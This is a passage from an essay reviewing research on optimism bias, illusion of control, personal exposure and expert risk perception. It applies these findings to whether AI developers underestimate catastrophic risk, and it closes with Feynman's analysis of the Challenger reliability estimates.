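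Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this finding is another artefact. Part of their case concerns people who have reason to think they differ from the average. Suppose someone puts their own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The standard task would count this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but for this person it is good news because robbery is rarer than they had thought. Their original odds were one-sixth of the average person's (1 to 9 against 2 to 3). Using the same ratio with the new average, they should lower their own estimate from 10% to 6.7%, which the researcher would record as a refusal to accept bad news. In five experiments, Shah and colleagues found no optimistic updating when they analysed the data by several methods. They added that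 every available method had important weaknesses and that no robust test yet existed.

Garrett and Sharot replied that two earlier studies had already dealt with misclassified answers by sorting the news according to people's beliefs about the average, and that the asymmetry had remained. They also attributed Shah and colleagues' results to the choice of events, most of which were rare, which leaves people more room to revise an estimate downward than upward. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who answered at random. With the skewed list of events, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant "bias", optimistic for bad events and pessimistic for good ones. With a list centred on 50%, only about 5% did. Both sides therefore accept that the task can produce an asymmetry when there is no real bias, but they disagree about whether the original version did.

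Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment using everyday events that could happen in the coming month, with probabilities balanced around 50%. For unpleasant events, people moved their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. The gap was much smaller for pleasant events, at 8.7 and 7.8 points. The analysis covered 142 Americans in their twenties, and the researchers had excluded 56 of the original 200 participants for signs of depression. Since other studies find little or no asymmetry in depressed people, the asymmetry would probably be weaker among young adults in general.

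Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, may provide the best evidence that optimistic updating is real. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each of 27 people should have changed their estimates. Ideal updating would have produced slightly larger changes after bad news, by about 0.9 points, but participants made larger changes after good news, by about 1.1 points. An artefact that also affects ideal reasoners can't explain this difference from ideal reasoning, though the sample and effect were small. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* made a similar comparison and found widespread conservatism, meaning that people changed their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires.

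Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) raised the next challenge in *Optimism where there is none*. They reported that people also update asymmetrically about neutral events, changing their estimates more when an event turns out to be less likely than they had thought, which hope can hardly explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data from all four of Burton's experiments and ran one of their own with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent. Their main analysis found no asymmetry (p = 0.74), and they concluded that the effect doesn't exist.

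In the pooled reanalysis of Burton's data, one of four methods showed a clear effect, and the other three fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07). In Garrett and Sharot's data, two of the additional methods showed people revising their estimates more after learning that a neutral event was more likely than after learning that it was less likely, and a third showed the opposite. Neutral events should produce no such difference, and since the methods disagree about its direction, none of them is a very safe guide to small effects elsewhere.

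The original finding has at least some independent support. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) found that healthy people updated more after good news about unpleasant events, and that people with depression did not. Punit Shah was part of the team. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive. Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* had suggested that Shah's group and the defenders of the bias run a joint experiment, which still seems the best way to settle the matter.

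Even if the defenders are right, their evidence gives little support to the idea that AI developers underestimate the risk of extinction. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) tested people's estimates of both their own risk and the population's. The asymmetry was robust for people's own risk, but their prior beliefs could account for it in the population estimates. The chance that AI causes human extinction is a risk to the whole population, so the population result is the closer match.

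### Does wanting an outcome make it seem more likely?

The popular explanation for optimism is wishful thinking, meaning that people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. Experiments have given this little support. Harris and colleagues note that Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for the effect using visual displays of probability and called it elusive. In Harris and colleagues' own studies, the desirability of an outcome did not predict how likely people thought it was, and people judged severe outcomes more likely than neutral ones.

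An optimistic forecast may not be a sincere belief. Simmons and Massey (2012) note that when people can influence an event, they may state a hopeful forecast to motivate themselves, as with a deadline they intend to meet. A company that calls its next system safe may be setting a goal in the same way. To test whether people believe their optimistic forecasts, Simmons and Massey paid American football fans for correct predictions. Fans were as optimistic about their own team for a $50 prize as for a $5 one, which suggests that they believed what they predicted. According to Garrett and Sharot, Shah and colleagues also allow that optimism may be real among sports fans and smokers. Wishful thinking therefore seems to occur in particular groups with strong attachments. Developers who have spent years on a system might be one of these groups, but a general human tendency is not enough reason to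 assume so.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any claim that a group of people is too optimistic, whether about cancer or about AI.

1. What is the yardstick? A claim of absolute optimism needs an actual rate or outcome. If the hazard has never happened, the "truth" is usually somebody else's estimate, and that person may be the one who is wrong.
2. Would unbiased people give the same answers? Imagine 100 people who know their own fate, work out what each would answer on the survey's scale, and take the average. If it isn't zero, an average below zero proves nothing.
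3. How common is the event? Apparent optimism about a rare bad event is what the artefacts predict. Look for results on common bad events and rare good ones. If the same people look pessimistic about those, the optimism is probably not real.
4. Did respondents make one comparison or two separate estimates, and over what period? Be suspicious of an effect that depends on either choice.
5. Who is in the sample, and whom did the researchers leave out? A small sample will often miss the few people the event will hit.
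6. Do the members of the group have good reason to think they differ from the comparison group? Non-smokers do, and so might engineers at a company that tests its systems unusually well.
7. Does the same error appear when nothing is at stake? People who misjudge the odds of drawing a red counter for no money are bad at probability, which is a different problem.
8. Has anyone who doubted the effect managed to reproduce it, and does it survive more than one method of analysis?
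9. Is the claim about the group's own risk or about the risk to everyone? Evidence that people are too hopeful about their own future does not show that they are too hopeful about the world's.

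## How perceived control changes risk estimates

People tend to be more optimistic about hazards they think they can control. This matters for AI developers, who can test, delay or switch off what they build. Much of the early research, including Langer's lottery experiment, used games of chance, where any belief in control is mistaken. In another experiment, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to predict thirty coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right exactly half the time. Those whose correct guesses came early overestimated how many they had got right and expected to do better in future games. Of all the participants, 40% thought they would improve with practice.

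Jenkins and Ward found in 1965 that people mistake success for control. They asked participants to try to light a lamp marked "Score" by pressing buttons, warned them that the buttons might do nothing, and then asked them to judge how much control they had. The judgements rose with how often the lamp lit up but bore no relation to the participants' actual control. An AI company whose systems have behaved well so far is in a similar position, because its record does not show how much of that behaviour came from its precautions.

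Presson and Benassi's (1996) meta-analysis of the experiments, *Illusion of Control*, found a positive effect on average. But they noted that few of the experiments had measured whether people thought they were influencing the outcome. Many had instead measured whether people thought they could predict it.

Experiments on pure chance can also detect only overestimates of control, since nobody can believe they have less than none. Collins raises this objection in *The illusion of the illusion of control* against the usual advice that we control less than we think. Collins describes work by Gino, Sharek and Moore, who varied how reliably a mouse click changed a colour on a screen. People with little control overestimated it, while people with a lot underestimated it. Developers have some control over their systems, so they could make either mistake. The engineer who put the risk of extinction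 at 2%, trusting developers to stop an escaping system 80% of the time, would be too pessimistic if they would really stop it 90% of the time, because the risk would then be 1%.

Working in a risky profession does not remove the illusion of control. *Trading on illusions* tested 107 traders at four financial organisations. The traders watched a moving graph and tried to raise its value with three keys that, unknown to them, had no effect. Those who thought they had done well had lower ratings from their managers and lower pay. The illusion may have made them worse traders, but the study was correlational, so something else about them could explain both the illusion and the poorer performance.

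### Control and comparative optimism

Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control were significantly more optimistic about their own risk relative to other people's. An earlier version of the analysis, cited by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, covered 21 studies and found a correlation of 0.49, which would correspond to about a quarter of the variation in comparative optimism (0.49² = 0.24). The strength of the link varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, whether they were at high risk, and how the researchers measured optimism, so the same figure may not hold for engineers at an AI company.

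People who feel little control can become comparatively pessimistic instead of optimistic. In four studies, Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that perceived control determined whether people thought themselves better or worse off than others. In *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, Morgan, Reidy and Probst (2019) found a similar pattern in a small sample. The 38 younger adults felt more control over household accidents than the 40 older adults, and were comparatively optimistic while the older adults were pessimistic. The younger adults also reported having had more accidents. However, the two age groups differ in many ways besides their sense of control.

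The usual explanation is that people expect to take precautions that others neglect. Since the same precautions are open to everyone, believing that a hazard is controllable implies a below-average personal risk only if people also think they will use those precautions better than others. Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, found both beliefs in a survey of 8,696 Dutch-speaking adults during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They asked how much control individuals had over whether they caught the virus. Respondents who saw more control were more optimistic about their own chances, and respondents on the whole claimed to follow the rules better than the average person of their age and gender. The more optimistic respondents were about infection, the fewer sources of information they consulted.

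Some of this optimism may be justified, just as non-smokers can rightly think their risk of lung cancer is below average. Harris and colleagues therefore expect even unbiased people to show more comparative optimism about events they can control. In their study of 40 life events, controllability explained a further 6% of the variation between events after they accounted for how common each event was. Its effect also went in opposite directions for good and bad events, as expected if people use control to bring about good events and avoid bad ones.

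The link may also depend on whether a person has already decided to act. In *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) compared people weighing whether to do something (a "deliberative" mindset) with people planning how to carry out a decision (an "implemental" mindset). The planners were more optimistic about their own risk of bad events relative to other people's, and the size of the difference depended on how controllable the events seemed. An engineer preparing a release is in a similar position to the planners. If the finding applies, a company would get a more sober estimate by asking its engineers about risk before it commits to the release.

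### Drivers and passengers

*It Won't Happen to Me* (McKenna, 1993) compared people's expectations of having a car accident as a driver and as a passenger, to test whether their optimism came from general hopefulness about the future or from a sense of control. The hazard is much the same for both, but the driver has more control. Generally hopeful people should expect to avoid accidents in either seat, while optimism that comes from a sense of control should be stronger when people are driving.

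People rated an accident as much less likely when they imagined driving than when they imagined being a passenger. They also thought they were much less likely to drive into the car in front than to be hit from behind. McKenna took the results as support for an illusion of control rather than general optimism.

The rear-end collisions make a good test because every two-car collision has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so hitting and being hit must be equally common across all drivers. Most drivers could still be right to think themselves unlikely to hit the car in front, if a careless minority causes most of the crashes. McKenna also compared a tyre blowout with a crash on a sharp bend, but Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that these may differ in frequency and severity as well as in control.

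Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The Effect of Perceived Control on Risk Taking*, showed 96 drivers the same kind of traffic scenes on video. They told half to imagine driving the vehicle and the other half to imagine being passengers. The imaginary drivers chose significantly faster speeds, but the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, which gaps in traffic they would accept, or when they would overtake. If the four measures were independent and there were no real effect, at least one would still reach the usual 5% threshold by luck about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), so the speed result alone is modest evidence. It also concerns how much risk people would accept, not how much they thought there was, and the imaginary drivers may have thought the higher speed just as dangerous as the passengers did.

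In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) found that drivers gave the lowest risk ratings and observers the highest. In *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, Doğan (2006) asked 307 Turkish drivers to rate risks both as a driver and as a passenger. The ratings differed between the two roles, and drivers with a stronger illusion of control had been in more accidents, especially ones in which they played an active part. This fits the idea that the illusion leads people to take risks, but Doğan measured everything in one survey and could not show whether the illusion came before the accidents.

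Drivers and passengers can reasonably estimate risk differently, because a driver knows when they are about to brake and a passenger doesn't, and passengers often know little about the driver's skill. But DeJoy (1989) concluded in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* that optimism about accidents seems to arise because people persistently overestimate their control over events.

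A driver and passenger in the same car also share one hazard, because any crash involves them both. If the driver puts the chance of a crash on a trip at 1 in 1,000 and the passenger puts it at 1 in 500, at least one of them is wrong. A shared car is the closest the driving studies come to the situation of AI developers and the public. But the imagined passenger in McKenna's questions was riding with a different driver, so the two answers described different trips and could both be right.

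### Whose risk the sense of control changes

The finding that a sense of control mainly lowers people's estimates of their own risk rests on little data. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found only three studies with usable results that reported separate estimates for oneself and for others. The correlations below come from two of them. A negative correlation means that people who felt more in control gave lower risk estimates.

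| People asked | Hazard | Correlation with own risk | Correlation with others' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 heterosexual people at low risk | HIV infection | −0.14 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 493 heterosexual people at high risk | HIV infection | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 147 gay men at high risk | HIV infection | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| 84 Dutch secondary school pupils | Five hazards, including cancer and a drinking problem | −0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |

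The remaining study, of 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, had a similar result. Visitors who felt less in control gave higher estimates of their own risk of HIV, but their estimates for others were not reliably different.

These correlations are small. Even the largest, −0.33, accounts for about a tenth of the variation in people's estimates of their own risk. It is also unclear what causes what, because people who have been careful have good reason both to feel in control and to think they are safe.

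The gay men are the exception most relevant to AI. Those who felt more in control gave lower risk estimates for other people as well as for themselves, by about the same amount. They may have been thinking of a precaution that anyone in the group could take, so believing that it worked lowered their estimate of everyone's risk. Developers who trust a safety technique that any company could use might reason in the same way. In the other groups, feeling in control had little effect on estimates of the risk to others. If developers are like those groups, feeling in control will mainly make them think that they themselves are safer, and will have little effect on their estimate of a danger to the public.

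### Choosing a risk is different from controlling it

People often choose to run the risks they control, as drivers do, so control and choice are easy to confuse. In *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) separated control over a risk from volition, the choice to face it. Control made people judge a risk to be smaller, but volition made them judge it to be larger. They proposed that volition has this effect because people anticipate more regret over a bad outcome they could have avoided by staying away.

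Older research on risk perception also treated voluntariness and control separately. Doğan's review describes studies from the late 1970s that listed "involuntariness" and "uncontrollability" among nine features affecting how risky a hazard seems. Lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences belonged to a group of features called dread risk, which correlated strongly with how risky people thought a hazard was.

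People may accept more danger to gain control. According to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, a 1994 study by Klein and Kunda found that people preferred controllable risks to less dangerous uncontrollable ones because they thought they could handle the controllable risks better than others could.

The founders of an AI company have both chosen the risk and gained some control over it, so on Nordgren and colleagues' account the two should have opposite effects on their risk estimates. An engineer who joins a project already under way may feel in control without feeling responsible for the choice, and would then anticipate less regret. The public has neither chosen the risk nor gained control over it. If a survey measured only how much control developers had, researchers could mistake the effect of choice for an effect of control.

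### When people overestimate a disaster they could prevent

People can also give higher estimates for events that can be controlled. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, showed participants the odds clearly. Participants judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were nearly neutral, although the displayed odds were the same. Harris and colleagues later found the same severity effect in experiments that included dice throws.

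Their explanation is that someone who underestimates a preventable disaster may fail to prevent it, while someone who overestimates it only wastes some effort on precautions. When people are unsure of a probability, it can therefore make sense to lean toward a higher estimate.

Suppose an engineer thinks a dam's chance of failing is equally likely to be 2%, 4% or 6%. The penalty is 9 for each percentage point of underestimation and 1 for each point of overestimation. If the engineer says 4%, the penalty is 2 if the truth is 2%, 0 if it is 4% and 18 if it is 6%, an average of 6.7. If the engineer says 6%, the penalties are 4, 2 and 0, an average of 2. So 6% is the better answer, even though the engineer's average expectation is 4%. With equal penalties, 4% would be best. In general, if the penalty per point is *a* for underestimating and *b* for overestimating, the best answer is the lowest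 one that the person thinks has at least an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of not being too low, which is 9/10 here.

The argument assumes that someone has some control over the outcome. If nobody can prevent the dam from failing, a higher estimate saves nobody, and the engineer has no reason to raise or lower it. But preventability may not be the whole explanation, since nobody can influence the dice throws in the later experiments.

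This is consistent with the studies in which control lowers estimates, because the comparisons are different. A driver may judge a crash less likely than a passenger does and still judge a fatal crash more likely than an equally likely harmless one. The experiments described here do not show which effect is larger for a severe hazard that people can control.

Psychologists once expected people to be more optimistic about severe events, reasoning that the more frightening an event is, the more strongly people will deny that it could happen to them. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found little support for this. In seven of eight correlational studies, severity was unrelated to comparative optimism. The eighth, which covered Japanese and Canadian students, linked greater severity to greater optimism, but only when the students compared themselves with others directly, not when they estimated their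 own risk and other people's separately. Students in the medical-test experiment lost their optimism when the condition was serious but not when it was mild, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for anxiety. If anxiety is what reduces optimism, knowing that a hazard is severe may have little effect on people who feel calm about it.

A probability that includes a safety margin, even for good reasons, is no longer the person's honest estimate, and whoever receives it may add another margin. The engineer would do better to report 4%, say how uncertain that estimate is, and strengthen the dam because being wrong could do so much harm.

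### From drivers to developers

The finding from these studies most likely to apply to developers is that people take success as a sign of control, as the coin tossers with early luck and the button pressers did. Developers who have corrected many small failures have better evidence of control than these participants had, because their corrections really worked. But that evidence is about the kinds of failure that have already occurred, and a more capable system might fail in a new way.

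Small errors about control can also matter more in AI than in most of these experiments. A developer who thinks their colleagues would stop 99% of dangerous failures, when they would stop 95%, underestimates the remaining risk fivefold. On a survey scale from 1 to 5, both levels of control would probably get the same rating.

Developers, however, mostly share control with other people. The driver and the COVID-19 respondents were thinking about what an individual could do, whereas an engineer who thinks a company could halt a dangerous system is mostly relying on managers and other engineers. The engineer's confidence may therefore reflect a view of other people's competence, and these studies provide little evidence about how such confidence affects a risk estimate. A company also controls only its own systems. Its engineers can do little about a rival's system, just as a driver can do little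 about being hit from behind. They could be entirely right about how well they control their own systems and still underestimate the total risk by overlooking those of other companies.

Most of the hazards in these studies were also familiar. Drivers have seen crashes and can look up how often they happen, and the people in the severity experiments were given the odds. Nobody has such figures for an AI catastrophe. Without them, a sense of control can affect estimates more, but dread can do so just as much, and neither the driving studies nor the severity experiments show which would have the larger effect.

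The severity argument might reverse for developers, because it depends on who is harmed by each mistake. Suppose that overestimating the danger would delay an engineer's project and lose the company its lead, while underestimating it would mostly harm strangers. If the engineer counts only personal losses, the 9 and the 1 in the dam example could swap, and the estimate that minimizes those losses would fall from 6% to 2%. Extinction would kill the engineer too, which pushes the estimate back up by an amount that depends on how heavily the engineer weighs a remote chance of dying against a certain delay.

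## How personal exposure and working with a hazard change risk estimates

If AI developers give low risk estimates because they feel personally safe, people who have just lost that feeling should give higher ones. Researchers can roughly test this by questioning people who have recently lived through a disaster.

### After an earthquake

Three days after the Loma Prieta earthquake struck northern California in October 1989, Burger and Palmer asked students at a university near the epicentre how likely nine events were to happen to them and to other people. One of the events was being seriously hurt in a natural disaster, such as an earthquake, flood or storm. Three months later, a second group of students from the same university answered the same questions. According to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, both groups were generally optimistic about themselves, but the first group thought they were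 no safer from natural disasters than other people, while the second group was optimistic about natural disasters too.

The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk to others and differed only about their own. The earthquake seems to have made students feel more exposed without changing how dangerous they thought natural disasters were in general. But different students answered each time, and none had answered before the earthquake, so we can't tell whether individual students lost their optimism and then regained it.

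The effect may also last longer than three months. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, Helweg-Larsen collected people's judgements over five months. *Optimistic bias in relation to preparedness for earthquakes* (Spittal, McClure and colleagues, 2005) reports that these people were optimistic about nine other misfortunes but not about being injured in an earthquake. Helweg-Larsen attributed the difference from Burger and Palmer's results to the questions, because Burger and Palmer had asked about natural disasters in general, while the Northridge questions were only about earthquakes.

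Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd discuss several reasons why a bad experience might reduce optimism. It could weaken people's belief that they control what happens to them, or make it easier for them to picture themselves as victims. It could also lead them to overestimate how common the event is, which would raise their estimate of everybody's risk. Only two studies, Burger and Palmer's and one on AIDS risk, allow a check on this last possibility, and neither supports it. In the AIDS study, people who had already had a sexually transmitted disease gave higher estimates of their own risk but not of other people's.

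People without such experience can expect a disaster and still feel safe from it. Spittal and colleagues cite research in which 80% of participants expected to experience a major earthquake, but most thought it would not harm them or their property.

Spittal and colleagues surveyed 358 residents of Wellington, New Zealand, a city on a major fault that had not had a major earthquake since 1855. They asked residents to suppose that one struck, so the answers concern only exposure, not the chance of an earthquake. On a seven-point scale, residents rated their own chance of harm at 4.29, slightly below an acquaintance's at 4.42. They rated themselves no safer than Wellington's residents in general, and expected more damage to their own homes than to the acquaintance's. They also thought they were better prepared than others, and those who claimed the biggest advantage had on average taken more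 precautions. The survey found little sign of a general feeling of invulnerability, even in a city with no recent disaster.

### After a terrorist attack

Two months after the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran the national survey in which Americans estimated risks for themselves and for the average American. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Lerner thought even the lower figure was far too high. It would have meant about 57 million of the country's 285 million people being affected in a single year. Respondents thought they were safer than average but still greatly overestimated their own risk.

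The survey also contained an experiment. Before asking about risk, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to write about what made them most angry, afraid or sad about the attacks, then showed a picture and played a recording to strengthen that emotion. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's risk estimates and anger lowered them. Because of the random assignment, differences in what people knew about terrorism cannot explain the result. Researchers could test the hypothesis about AI in the same way, by having a random half of developers write about what makes them feel safe before they estimate a risk.

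Nobody in the experiment answered in a neutral mood, though, and an ordinary survey might not have produced averages of 20% and 48%.

In *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) used the same survey and found that people who lived more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center gave lower estimates of their own risk from terrorism. The correlation was weak (about −0.1) and appeared only among men, adults, white people and Republicans. Distance was unrelated to estimates of the average American's risk, which makes sense because that risk does not depend on where the respondent lives.

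Experience and distance were therefore associated with people's estimates of their own risk, but they did not clearly affect estimates for others in any of these studies. If developers are similar, having a secure job would have little effect on how likely they think it is that AI will put other people out of work. But no study here concerns a hazard like extinction, where the risk to oneself and the risk to everyone are the same.

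### People who work with the hazard

People who work beside a hazard every day can see less danger in it than outsiders do. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear plant, using questions that earlier surveys had put to lay people and industrial workers. The employees thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the general public did. Low exposure cannot explain this, since a serious accident could harm the staff before anyone else. The cause must be something else, such as what they know or how far they feel in control.

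People who work with a hazard may think it less risky partly because they trust the people in charge. *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), also based on 428 plant workers, found that those who trusted top management more thought nuclear power safer. This is some evidence about how people judge risks when control depends on colleagues and managers, as it does for most AI developers. It does not show that trust lowers risk estimates, because workers who already think a plant is safe may trust its managers for that reason, and well-managed plants may really be safer.

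Knowledge could also affect risk estimates. At two Swedish nuclear plants, employees who knew less about radiation saw greater risks from it in their own jobs. But Sjöberg, in *Risk perception and credibility*, points out that experts may have formed their view of a risk before they became experts, and chosen their field partly because of it. Someone who finds nuclear power frightening is unlikely to apply for a job at a reactor, and people who fear AI may likewise avoid jobs at AI companies.

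Surveys of toxicologists can compare people with similar training but different employers. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about chemicals. The two groups differed widely, especially over how much the dose matters, and toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada. Toxicologists there also saw much less risk than the public, and their views again varied with their employer.

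British toxicologists in industry also had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in academia, according to *Evaluating Chemical Risks*. When the toxicologists read the same technical summaries of animal studies, they disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were. They doubted that animal studies could predict effects on people, yet were fairly confident that human risks could be assessed accurately. An AI developer could similarly doubt that laboratory tests predict how a system will behave in use, while trusting the company's overall safety assessment.

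The gap between industry and academic toxicologists is unlikely to come from personal exposure, since both encounter much the same chemicals at home. Companies may influence their scientists' views or attract scientists who already hold those views.

Risk estimates can also vary with a scientist's field. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk than those in federal organisations, private laboratories or business consulting. Life scientists study the organisms that radiation harms, while physicists and engineers are more likely to work on producing or containing it. People who study AI's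 effects on society and people who build AI systems may differ in a similar way, even if they feel equally safe.

About 2,400 laboratory scientists answered an international safety survey whose early results came out in January 2013. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reported that 86% thought their laboratories were safe places to work, but just under half had been injured, with injuries ranging from animal bites to inhaling chemicals. At least three in ten must therefore have been injured and still thought their laboratory safe. Perceived invulnerability could explain this, but so could minor injuries, since a scientist who was once bitten by a mouse can reasonably call the laboratory safe. To show that people underestimated their risk, the survey would have needed to ask how likely they thought they were to be injured in the coming year, and then count the injuries.

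EHS Today, a magazine about workplace safety, reported that 94% of senior researchers thought their laboratories had appropriate safety measures, compared with 69% of junior researchers. Senior researchers usually decide what the measures are, and junior researchers do more of the work at the bench. The gap fits the idea that control makes people feel safe, and also the idea that people higher up hear less about what goes wrong.

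### Whether experts judge risks better

These studies suggest that experts see less risk than the public, but the pattern may not be reliable. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately than lay people. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic characteristics known to be associated with risk judgements. In the terrorism survey, for example, men saw less risk than women. A mostly male group of experts, as groups of AI developers usually are, could therefore give lower estimates than the public for reasons unrelated to expertise.

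According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, only one earlier study had tested whether experts judged the size of a risk correctly. In that study, 15 experts from different fields estimated annual deaths from various causes more accurately than lay people did. Fifteen experts are too few to settle the matter, and annual deaths are an unusually easy case because the answers are on record.

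In a broader review of experts' estimates, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, the same three researchers concluded that poor probability judgements are common in fields where experts lack background data or do not learn how their predictions turned out. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. AI developers get this kind of feedback about software faults and failed tests, but not about catastrophes. Their technical knowledge may therefore not make their estimates of catastrophic risk much more accurate, and those estimates could be too high as easily as too low.

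### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) draws on research into the guidance systems of nuclear missiles to argue that certainty about a technology is highest at a middle distance from the work, and that it is an oversimplification to think trust rises steadily with knowledge. The people who produce the knowledge about a technology, such as the engineers who test a missile's accuracy, know how many assumptions went into the results and are fairly uncertain about them. People one step away, who are committed to the missile programme but only use the results, are much more certain. Uncertainty is high again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users form a dip in the middle, which gives the idea its name.

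Certainty about a safety claim can lead to a low estimate of risk, though the two are different. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000. A manager who accepts the analysis repeats that figure. An engineer who worked on it thinks there is a 1% chance that it relies on a false assumption, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10. The engineer's estimate is therefore 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher than the manager's.

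If developers underestimate risk because they feel safe or in control, the people who build and test AI systems should give low estimates. If MacKenzie is right, they should give higher estimates than the managers and sales staff who rely on their results. Under either explanation, a company's staff as a whole could see less risk than its outside critics, so a survey that pools all staff cannot show which explanation is correct. Researchers would have to compare the people who produce the safety evidence with colleagues who only read summaries of it.

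The line between people who produce safety evidence and people who rely on it is hard to draw inside a large AI company. An engineer who writes training code knows its weaknesses firsthand, but may know the results of the company's tests for dangerous behaviour only from a report. Most developers may therefore rely on other people's evidence about the safety of the whole system, and this may make them overconfident even if they don't feel invulnerable. People who produce the evidence can also be overconfident, because someone who has spent years on a simulation may come to trust it more than an outsider would.

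### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

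Estimates for the main engines alone varied at least as much.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of a main-engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that at least one new kind of failure would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gave a failure risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

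There was a longer record for the solid-fuel booster rockets. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that success was almost certain or that it ought to be.

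The shuttle's flight record supports the engineers' estimate over management's. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the chance of loss on each flight were 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two in 135 flights would be about 39%. At management's 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. The record does not prove that 1 in 100 was exactly right, and NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, but the two losses almost rule out management's figure.

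NASA officials had treated warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints, although the design allowed for no erosion at all. On one flight, the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, which has already failed to perform as designed. Like the people in Jenkins and Ward's experiment who thought they controlled the lamp because they saw it light up, the officials took successful flights as evidence that they understood the seals.

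Personal exposure does not explain the thousandfold gap, because neither the managers nor the engineers were going to fly, and the engineers still put the risk at 1 in 100. Control fits better, since managers could approve or stop a launch and most engineers could only advise. But managers were also further from the test results and had to answer to the people who funded NASA. Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure, neither of which requires anyone to have felt invulnerable. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, in which case the figure was not an honest estimate. Or they may have believed it, which would show an almost incredible failure to communicate with their own engineers.

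The gap between the Marshall engineers and their managers matches the certainty trough. The Rocketdyne engineers don't fit it, because they worked for the company that made the engine, yet their estimate was 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers'. Their employer had an interest in the engine's reputation, though Feynman does not say whether that affected them. The highest estimate came from an independent consultant.

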